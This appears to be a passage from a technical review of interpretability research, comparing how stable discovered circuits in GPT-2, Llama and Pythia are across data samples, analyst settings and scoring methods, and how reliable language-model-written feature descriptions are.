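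The experiments used three tasks. One was the Mary-and-John task. Another was subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. In the third, greater-than, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" and should continue with a number above 41. The models were GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times larger, and a version of Llama trained further to follow instructions.

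They measured the overlap between the circuits' connections with the Jaccard index. If two circuits of 25 connections share 18, they contain 32 different connections in total, so the index is 18/32, or 0.56. The average index under the bootstrap was also 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Two random sets of 25 connections from GPT-2 small would almost never share even one.

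They also changed the data in two other ways, by drawing fresh datasets and by paraphrasing the prompts. The last column gives the share of inputs on which the bootstrap circuits' output differed from the full model's.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrased prompts | Error (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
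| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Mary-and-John, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Mary-and-John, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 44% |

The bootstrap average includes GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement, which is probably trivial because the model's circuit for that task consists of a single connection with most settings. Without that score, the average is 0.50. The paraphrasing average excludes agreement because the team judged those prompts too simple to paraphrase. For the five combinations that went through all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

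Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to shifts in the kind of prompt. But the bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between fresh datasets of the same size, so the two tests should give similar results. Llama's error on the Mary-and-John task also fell from 66% with the bootstrap to 15% with fresh datasets. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the size or make-up of the datasets. The 0.56 may reflect that difference as much as the effect of resampling in general.

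They also found that circuits were less stable in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and suggest that the methods don't scale easily. But on two of the three tasks, the Llama circuits gave a different output from the full model on at least two thirds of inputs. A circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour is a poor explanation of it, whether or not the circuit is stable. Llama's agreement circuits are the clearest example, since they are among the more stable circuits in the table but have the highest error.

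### Noise that more data can remove

Circuits can change between samples for two reasons. The search may be estimating the averages imprecisely, in which case more inputs or a better scoring method would help. Or the problem may be what statisticians call non-identifiability, where several incompatible circuits explain the behaviour equally well and no amount of data would single one out.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper from the same group, demonstrates it in networks small enough for the researchers to check every candidate. One of these networks computes XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are no further data to collect. Yet the team found 85 different circuits in this network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid interpretations, or accounts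 of what each of its parts computes, which makes roughly 45,000 complete explanations. The team also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could be carrying it out, and found 159 perfect matches with no superfluous parts.

The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network. In part of a network trained on images of handwritten digits, the team found 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy models, and a large network that has to perform many tasks at once might have fewer valid explanations.

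Méloux and colleagues say that the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. On GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes cluster around several values, as they would if the search jumped between a few distinct circuits, but a few borderline connections could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would be to enlarge the dataset step by step and see whether the overlap approaches 1, but the researchers leave separating the two causes to future work.

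At least some of the instability comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a flaw in EAP-IG and correct it. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted to the intact version in $K$ small steps and scores an activation $a$ as

$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)$$

where $M$ is the output measure, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ is the activation at that point. This counts every step equally, even if the activation moved a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each slope by the distance the activation actually moved:

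$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)\,\bigl(a^{k+1} - a^k\bigr)$$

Their counterexample shows the difference. Suppose there are three steps, and a connection's activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect on the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is what CEAP returns. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement (5/3) by the average slope (2/3) and gets 10/9. A second connection moves by 1 in every step with a constant slope of 1/3, and both methods correctly give it a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first connection above the second, although it has the smaller effect. (The scores printed in the paper for EAP-IG, 10/3 and 3, are both three times too large, but the order is the same.)

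To test the methods, Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four samples of 1,000 sentences from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each sample. They did this for the same three tasks on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Across samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and they reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. Some of the variation between samples therefore comes from the approximation, and better engineering can reduce it.

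They also found that some apparent variation comes from the measure of success. A circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly on a single sentence. They measure unfaithfulness as the gap between the circuit's effect and the model's, divided by the model's effect. For one sentence, it rose from 0.27 with 31 connections to around 80 as the circuit grew, although adding connections should help. Such extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is only 0.2 but the unfaithfulness is 20.

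### Sentences with a different structure

With better scoring, circuits still varied between sentence templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher took 1,000 agreement sentences that followed different templates, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and" or "The teachers the parent", and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

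The difference clearly mattered in one case, the two sentences quoted above, whose circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the sentence about teachers, the probability of the correct verb form exceeded that of the wrong form by 0.12 in the full model and by 0.07 in the sentence's own circuit. When the team used the circuit from the sentence about senators instead, the wrong form had the higher probability, by 0.22.

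They conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways. Training a model to have mostly zero weights makes its circuits smaller, but such models still used different circuits for different templates.

This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found between circuits from paraphrased prompts. But they averaged over a whole dataset before choosing each circuit, which hides differences between single sentences, and they didn't paraphrase the agreement task, where the two groups of templates were so distinct. The stronger reason for caution is that the reversed preference comes from a single pair of sentences. For most of the other pairs, there is evidence that the circuits look different, but no test of whether one can replace the other.

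### Circuits that look different and work alike

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran that test on a large scale, although they varied only the words in the input and kept its structure fixed. Their main task is copying, in which the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should produce the target. They drew the words from one of four bands, based on how often words occur in the models' training text, or from a control set that mixes the bands in natural proportions. The task is the same in every band, so a good circuit for rare words should also work for common ones.

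Researchers used a search method called ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent if it barely changes the model's output. They applied it to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each model, they ran the search on three independent samples of words for each of five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. In every model above 70 million parameters, each circuit on its own kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing a circuit left the model with an accuracy of at most 0.44%.

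The circuits nevertheless looked different. Pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest, compared with 0.763 and 0.366 for pairs from different bands. Changing the band therefore lowered the overlap only slightly more than drawing a new sample from the same band did. Someone who extracted a single circuit per band from the largest model would have found an overlap of about 0.37, and might well have concluded that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

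Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the connections that seemed specialized turned out to be general. They took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits, added them to the connections common to all the bands, and measured how much accuracy improved. The improvement on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band the connections came from, whereas connections specialized for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. The improvement on their own band was slightly larger in every model, but this difference disappeared when the team switched connections off in other ways.

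Circuits from the same band showed the same pattern. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three samples. But in every model, a circuit did about as well on another sample's sentences as on its own, with average accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original.

Redundancy can explain how this happens. Suppose a model can pass information through connection A or connection B, and needs only one of them. If a search tries removing A first, the behaviour doesn't change, so the search discards A and then has to keep B. With a slightly different sample of words, B might look less important at the start, and the search would discard B and keep A. The two circuits would share neither connection but behave identically. The backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit are the same kind of redundancy.

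The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. On a second task, a version of subject-verb agreement, the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models, which supports the idea that the imbalance isn't a general effect of word frequency.

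This study also casts doubt on the Llama results from the bootstrap experiment. In its models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits with the same number of connections recovered 79% to 99%. The high error of the Llama circuits may therefore come partly from the search method, and other methods might produce more stable circuits in models of that size.

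### Checking that the test can find a real difference

To check that the test could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues built a case with a known answer. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines which of two rules the model must follow. One rule requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it, while the other requires it to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

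Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The team then checked, without using any circuit search, whether the rules relied on different parts of the model. If they did, disabling the attention heads in the later layers should ruin only the copying, and disabling the neuron layers there should ruin only the memorised answers. Six models passed, and the team ran the same search and comparison on them as before.

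| | Same rule, new sample | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| How well the circuits or connections transfer | 0.999 | −0.056 |

The first transfer figure compares a circuit's accuracy on a new sample with its accuracy on its own sample. The second measures how much the connections specific to one rule improve accuracy on the other, as a share of the improvement on their own rule. It is close to zero, so those connections barely help with the other rule, whereas the same measure was at least 0.81 in the word-frequency experiment. The search can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models trained to have two. It is still unknown whether it would detect a subtler split between mechanisms in a language model trained on ordinary text.

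The conclusion also depends on how strictly researchers test a circuit. In the strict test, only the chosen connections carry their normal activity. In the more common, coarser test, choosing one of a component's outgoing connections lets all of them carry normal activity, including those the search rejected. An attention head in an early layer can feed hundreds of later inputs, so choosing one of its connections can preserve hundreds of others.

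Makou and colleagues applied both versions of the test to the connections shared by all five conditions. The coarse test gave higher accuracy in every model, by 22 percentage points in the smallest and 85 in the largest. In the largest model, the shared connections looked nearly perfect under the coarse test and almost useless under the strict one. Two teams could therefore publish very different accuracies for the same connections. The coarse test also hides differences between circuits, because it fills in many of the connections on which they disagree.

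### The part that recurs

If a single search returns one of many equivalent circuits, the published diagram is a poor basis for further work, because the next team's diagram will differ even if both are accurate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that there may be a stable "functional core" surrounded by connections that vary, but their index weights all connections equally, so it can't detect such a core.

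Makou and colleagues looked for such a core across the five conditions of their copying task by keeping only the connections that appear in every circuit. These shared connections kept 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Redundancy also explains this loss. If half the circuits use connection A and the other half use B, the shared part contains neither, and the computation breaks.

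A more lenient rule, which kept the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, worked much better. These majority cores recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in the four models above 70 million parameters. The smallest model does the task too poorly for a reliable estimate. In the largest model, the majority cores had an average overlap of 0.656 with one another, compared with 0.366 for complete circuits from different bands. On the agreement task, the same rule gave cores that were on average about as accurate as the full circuits in all five models.

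If a model had three interchangeable routes and each appeared in a third of the circuits, the majority rule would discard all three. That evidently didn't happen often enough here to matter, but it could in larger models, which seem to have more redundancy. Listing how often each connection appears would preserve information that both rules discard.

The recurring part of the circuits also fits a copying mechanism that earlier researchers had found. Heads that attend to the previous token were more common than expected in the connections shared by all conditions, as were induction heads in the three largest models. In Pythia-1B, every head that the team labelled as an induction head belonged to this shared part. Heads that mostly attend to the first token of the text, and do no copying, were rarer than expected in the shared part. By contrast, 87% to 93% of the connections specific to one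 band appeared in only one of three samples.

The size of such a core depends on the inputs used to find it. Makou and colleagues varied the frequency of words within a fixed pattern and found that most of the computation was shared. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no connections in common, so a core computed across both groups would be nearly empty.

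## Circuits found by analysts who choose different settings

Running the same procedure on a new sample of sentences can change the circuit it finds. But two analysts rarely follow the same procedure. Each has to decide how to remove part of a network, how to measure the effect, and how large the effect must be for that part to count as in the circuit. These decisions can change both the circuit and its score, even when the model and the task stay the same.

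### The choices behind a faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list what a researcher must decide before testing a circuit:

- whether the units are layers, attention heads, neurons or SAE features
- whether to intervene on a whole component, on one of its connections or on a complete path from input to output
- what replaces the original activity, such as zeros, random noise, an average over other inputs or the activity on one corrupted input
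- whether to intervene at every word or only where the circuit is supposed to act
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

The researcher also picks a measure of the output and, in an automated search, a threshold that determines how many connections stay in the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two used the same settings.

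They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which recovers 87% of the model's logit difference under the method of Wang and colleagues. The score rose when they replaced the activity on individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they intervened at every word, or when the replacement came from a single corrupted sentence instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description, which specifies connections at particular words, had a median score well over 100%.

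Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on two sentences:

| | Right name's lead, full model | Right name's lead, circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 180% |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.95 | 127.5% |

Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 1.95/2.25, or 87%, while averaging the two shares gives 127.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. When Miller and colleagues averaged the shares instead, the real circuit's score also rose substantially.

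### What counts as removing a component

The replacement value also helps define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program instead of training, so they know exactly how it works. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are x. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

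To compute a proportion, the network needs a count of the letters it has read, and it uses one particular connection only for that count. If a researcher replaces the activity on this connection with its activity on another string, nothing changes, because the count at each position is the same in every string, so the connection looks dispensable. If the researcher replaces the activity with zeros, the network loses the count, and the connection looks essential.

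The ACDC paper treated the second circuit as the correct answer for this network, but it tested three search methods that use replacements from other inputs, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, then scored all three against the circuit that matches the methods' replacement value. All three recovered it perfectly.

Both circuits are correct, but for different questions. In the Mary-and-John task, when analysts replace activity with zeros, the circuit must include whatever leads the model to predict a name next. Replacing activity with an average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

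*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found the same split in a trained model, Qwen3-0.6B. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that strongly affected the model's answers to ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero left it unchanged. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions, so the neurons seemed to pass every usual check. But replacing their activity with that from another capital question barely changed the lead. The neurons are about equally active whatever the question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical strength of 2.53. They supply something constant that the model needs, and there is no sign that they carry information specific to Paris.

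The replacement value also affects which circuit a search returns. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 with a single threshold. The circuits had 353 connections on average when the discarded connections carried activity from another sentence, and 2,195 when they carried zeros. Chen and colleagues also varied the order in which the search visits the heads within a layer, which should not matter because the heads are numbered arbitrarily. When the replacement was activity from another sentence, 174 connections appeared in every run and 608 in at least one.

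### One task and 15,840 analyses

Miller and colleagues varied a few choices at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used their released software to vary seven choices together on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis. They run every version of an analysis they consider defensible and report the spread of results.

Social scientists have also given one question to many independent teams. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the factors researchers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation between teams' results. A grid avoids this problem because one program runs every combination of settings and records every choice, but it doesn't show which settings real analysts would pick.

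Mahale's grid combined seven search objectives, 22 ways to replace activity, four output measures, three thresholds, two sets of prompts and five random samples of sentences, for a total of 18,480 combinations. There are 22 ways to replace activity because five of the seven replacement methods need corrupted sentences, which come in four kinds. All the combinations were built from options in published software. Mahale fixed the plan and the criteria for success before the main run.

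One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
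| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common claims contradict each other about where in the network the behaviour arises. To measure disagreement overall, Mahale uses the flip rate, which is the chance that two different combinations produce different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ is the number that produced claim $c$. Suppose ten combinations split 5, 3 and 2 between three claims. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of combinations, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%. In Mahale's grid it was 73.2%. The highest possible value for nine claims is about 89%, reached when all nine are equally common.

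The circuits themselves also had little in common. The median pair had a Jaccard index of 0.04.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

The selected circuits range from 10 connections to 10,000, which is almost a third of the network. A third of the circuits have exactly 10 connections, and more than a quarter have 10,000. If a circuit of 10 connections lies inside one of 10,000, their Jaccard index is only 0.001. Based on the counts Mahale reports for each size, about 47% of pairs differ so much in size that their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.04 even if one circuit contained the other. The low median Jaccard index is therefore weak evidence that the searches identify different connections as important.

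Size also explains part of the contradiction between the two most common claims. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections got the claim "early layers, distributed", and they make up 87% of its occurrences. Random sets of that size also always produce one and the same claim, so the claim reflects the size of these circuits more than anything the search found. A short list of the strongest connections could lie mostly in late layers while a much longer list for the same network leans towards early ones.

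Mahale calculated how often claims would still differ if analysts agreed on one thing:

| What the analysts agree on | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of sentences | 73.1% |
| Set of prompts | 72.3% |
| Kind of corrupted sentence | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Output measure | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

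The small drops in most rows don't show that those choices are harmless, because all the other choices still vary. For instance, the sample of sentences makes little difference here, although Méloux and colleagues found that resampling alone changes circuits considerably.

The last row is the fairest test of whether circuits identify a place in the network. Its disagreement rate of 27.1% is lower than the 38.2% that Mahale found for random sets of connections of the same sizes, so the searches capture some information about location. But the 27.1% includes the largest circuits, which never disagree. At sizes below 5,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of same-size pairs gave different claims.

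These results come from one author, one model and one task. Mahale planned a second run on Pythia-160M but had not done it when the paper appeared in August 2026. More than half of the combinations also dropped out, at rates that depended on the output measure. Comprehensiveness usually means how much performance falls when a circuit is removed, and sufficiency how much performance the circuit retains on its own. Only 13 of 3,960 combinations failed to produce a circuit with comprehensiveness as the measure, compared with 3,083 with sufficiency. Half of the surviving circuits therefore passed a test that doesn't require them to do the task on their own.

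### A rule for when a claim is settled enough to file

Mahale studies claims as well as circuits because of the EU AI Act. Providers of high-risk AI systems must file technical documentation that describes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assesses the measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. A company could try to meet these duties with a circuit, but the wording Mahale quotes does not mention circuits, and a company could document its system in other ways.

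If a company did file a circuit, an auditor with the same model and software should reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale proposes a test for this. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. It then runs all the combinations and finds the share that produce the most common claim, $\pi^*$. The claim is fit to file at tolerance $\alpha$ if

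$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the combinations must agree. In the example with ten combinations, the most common claim has a share of 50% and fails. In Mahale's grid the share is 41.1%, which also fails. Mahale also tried more and less detailed versions of the claims, including a set written for people affected by a decision. All failed, and the best, a version with only two possible statements, reached 72.9%.

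The main attraction of this rule is that a regulator could apply it without deciding which settings are correct. But companies could pass it too easily, because listing few alternatives or wording claims vaguely increases agreement. The claim that a behaviour arises "somewhere in the network" would always pass. The rule also ignores combinations of settings that produce no circuit. If Mahale had counted those as disagreeing, the most common claim's share would have been under 20%.

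The rule also gives every combination equal weight, so the result depends on how finely someone divides the options. Adding three minor variants of one replacement method would give that method more weight. Settings that share a flaw could also lead to the same false claim.

### Different but equivalent, or simply different

A possible objection to Mahale's conclusion comes from Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with little overlap can be interchangeable. If the circuits in the grid all do the same thing, a second analyst with a different circuit has not found a different mechanism. Mahale's answer is that the circuits don't behave alike on individual sentences, and the evidence for this is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

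$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of sentences on which two circuits agree (both right or both wrong), and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each circuit is right on 90 of 100 sentences. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 81 and both wrong on about one, so they will agree on about 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 92, kappa is (92 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.56. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of sentences on average, but kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

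This doesn't establish that the circuits use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing if a circuit counts as right when it ranks the right name above the wrong one, as is usual for this task. Two circuits that both guess will have unrelated errors, and neither is a mechanism for the task. Kappa was also below 0.05 among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, but low kappa between two accurate circuits means only that their few errors fall on different sentences.

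Kappa may also be low because the two circuits in a pair were tested on different sentences. The five random seeds in Mahale's grid select the sentences, and Mahale doesn't specify whether both circuits were tested on the same ones. If they weren't, kappa compares results on unrelated sentences and will be close to zero however the circuits behave.

Makou and colleagues, whose study supports interchangeability, also report low values of kappa, the statistic Mahale uses to reject it. In their models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same word-frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Circuits from the same band come from separate samples of words, each with its own test examples, so mismatched examples may explain the near-zero values here too.

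The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different designs:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the words in the input | the analyst's settings |
| What stays fixed | the search method and replacement value | the model and the task |
| Circuits' own accuracy | at least 80% of the model's, above 70 million parameters | from 51% to 95% |
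| Test of equivalence | circuits run on one another's inputs, with a check on networks that have two known mechanisms | agreement on individual sentences |

Makou and colleagues compared circuits found by the same method, so they can't show that circuits from different methods are interchangeable. A second search method, though, also gave no advantage to the band a circuit came from. Mahale can show that the reported claim depends heavily on the settings, but not whether the network has one mechanism or several. Either way, that dependence is a problem for a regulator who has to compare two filings.

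Some circuits for the same task are not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one variant of a task on the other variants, in three models. It reports that a circuit transferred to all the other variants in fewer than half of the pairs. Overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

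The strongest case for equivalence comes from Chen and colleagues. They trained a search to find a set of connections that does the Mary-and-John task with everything else set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing those connections. With either set, the model chose the right name every time. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, giving a Jaccard index of 0.04, the same as the median in Mahale's grid.

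The overlap is small but may be important. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every set, but using only those 11 gave the right answer on more than 90% of sentences. Using only three of them gave 86.7% accuracy. When they barred the search from using these three, it could no longer find a set with more than 80% accuracy unless they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. So on the task as a whole, the alternative sets seem to share a few important connections and differ in the rest.

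Equally accurate circuits may also use different methods. The three connections run from the input through the first neuron layer to head 10.7 and then to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and others studied, which makes words less likely if they have already appeared. The wrong name appears twice in each sentence and the right name once, so suppressing names according to how often they appear could be enough to solve the task. If this tiny circuit works that way, it uses a shortcut available inside GPT-2 small rather than the three-step mechanism that Wang and colleagues described.

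Yavuz also found interchangeable groups of neurons. The test questions needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the simpler question made three small models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link is tentative.

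Comparing settings fairly would require keeping only the circuits that do the task, testing them on the same sentences, and checking whether the connections specific to one circuit can stand in for those specific to another. Nobody has yet done this across a grid like Mahale's.

In the meantime, an analyst can run a search under many settings and keep the connections that recur. *The Parliament in the Model* describes one such method, CIRCUS, which varies the scoring method, the examples and the threshold, and keeps connections that appear in more than half of the runs. The result no longer depends on one arbitrary choice, but it still depends on which settings the analyst includes. In Mahale's surviving grid, a majority vote would mostly reflect comprehensiveness, because that measure produced 52% of the circuits.

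## Scores for how readable neurons and features are

A dictionary has too many features for people to label, so language models write descriptions of what the features respond to, and other language models test those descriptions. The resulting autointerpretability score measures how well a description predicts when a neuron or feature is active. Researchers use these scores to argue that one type of SAE is easier to understand than another. In October 2026, a related figure, the share of a network's neurons that people can make sense of, set off a public argument about how opaque neural networks are.

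### How a description gets its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, built the first version of the method at OpenAI. Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and Saunders worked out how to score the explanations. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how reliable such scores are, using a procedure with five steps:

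1. The language model reads a large sample of text, and a program records how active the feature is on each token.
2. The program picks the ten passages on which the feature is most active and marks the tokens that activated it.
3. A language model called the explainer reads these passages and describes the feature in a sentence or two.
4. Another model, the scorer, receives the description but not the activity, and makes predictions about a set of passages.
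5. The program compares the predictions with the recorded activity.

The four common variants differ in what the scorer has to predict:

- **Simulation:** The scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token, from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Suppose the description is "words about baking" and the text is "The oven smelled good". If the predictions are 0, 9, 2 and 1 and the real activations are 0, 6, 0 and 2, the correlation is 0.92. A score of 0 is no better than chance.
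- **Detection:** The scorer sees ten passages that activate the feature and ten random ones, and decides which fit the description. If it accepts seven of the ten active passages and rejects six of the others, the score is the average of 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.65. Chance is 0.5.
- **Fuzzing:** The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that fit the description. Chance is again 0.5.
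- **Purity:** The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the program sorts the passages by the feature's activity. The score is high if the passages that express the concept come first. If the four most active passages are a match, a miss, a match and a match, the share of matches so far is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4 at the three matches, and the score is their average, 0.81.

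A description can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, if a feature is active only on the word "goal" and the explainer describes it as "football reports", the scorer will pick out many of the right passages but accept the wrong tokens within them.

### The same features under different procedures

Van der Ben and colleagues asked whether a feature keeps its score when only the procedure around it changes. They used SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model from Switzerland, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They varied four things:

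- **Corpus:** the Pile (the text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 on which a feature was most active
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. For comparison, the team also scored three types of SAE (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard) with the procedure fixed.

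They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between different features' scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score as the procedure changes. The ICC is close to 1 if the same features' descriptions score well in every run. It is close to 0 if one feature's scores differ between runs as much as two different features' scores do, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues consider anything under 0.5 poor. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

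| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description changed scores little, except in fuzzing, so the scorer mostly responds to the description's meaning. Detection was the most stable measure, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. But fuzzing averaged only 0.51 to 0.57 in all their experiments, barely above chance. When nearly every feature scores close to 0.5, a second run has few real differences between features to reproduce. Fuzzing's low ICC may therefore be due more to the scorer's inability to do the task with these prompts than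 to a flaw in fuzzing itself.

Low agreement between corpora can also be legitimate, since a feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text. The explainer described one Pythia feature as responding to species of bacteria and infections in the Pile, and to computer viruses in GitHub code. Both descriptions had high simulation scores (0.87 and 0.79). But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text, and van der Ben and colleagues attribute this to sampling.

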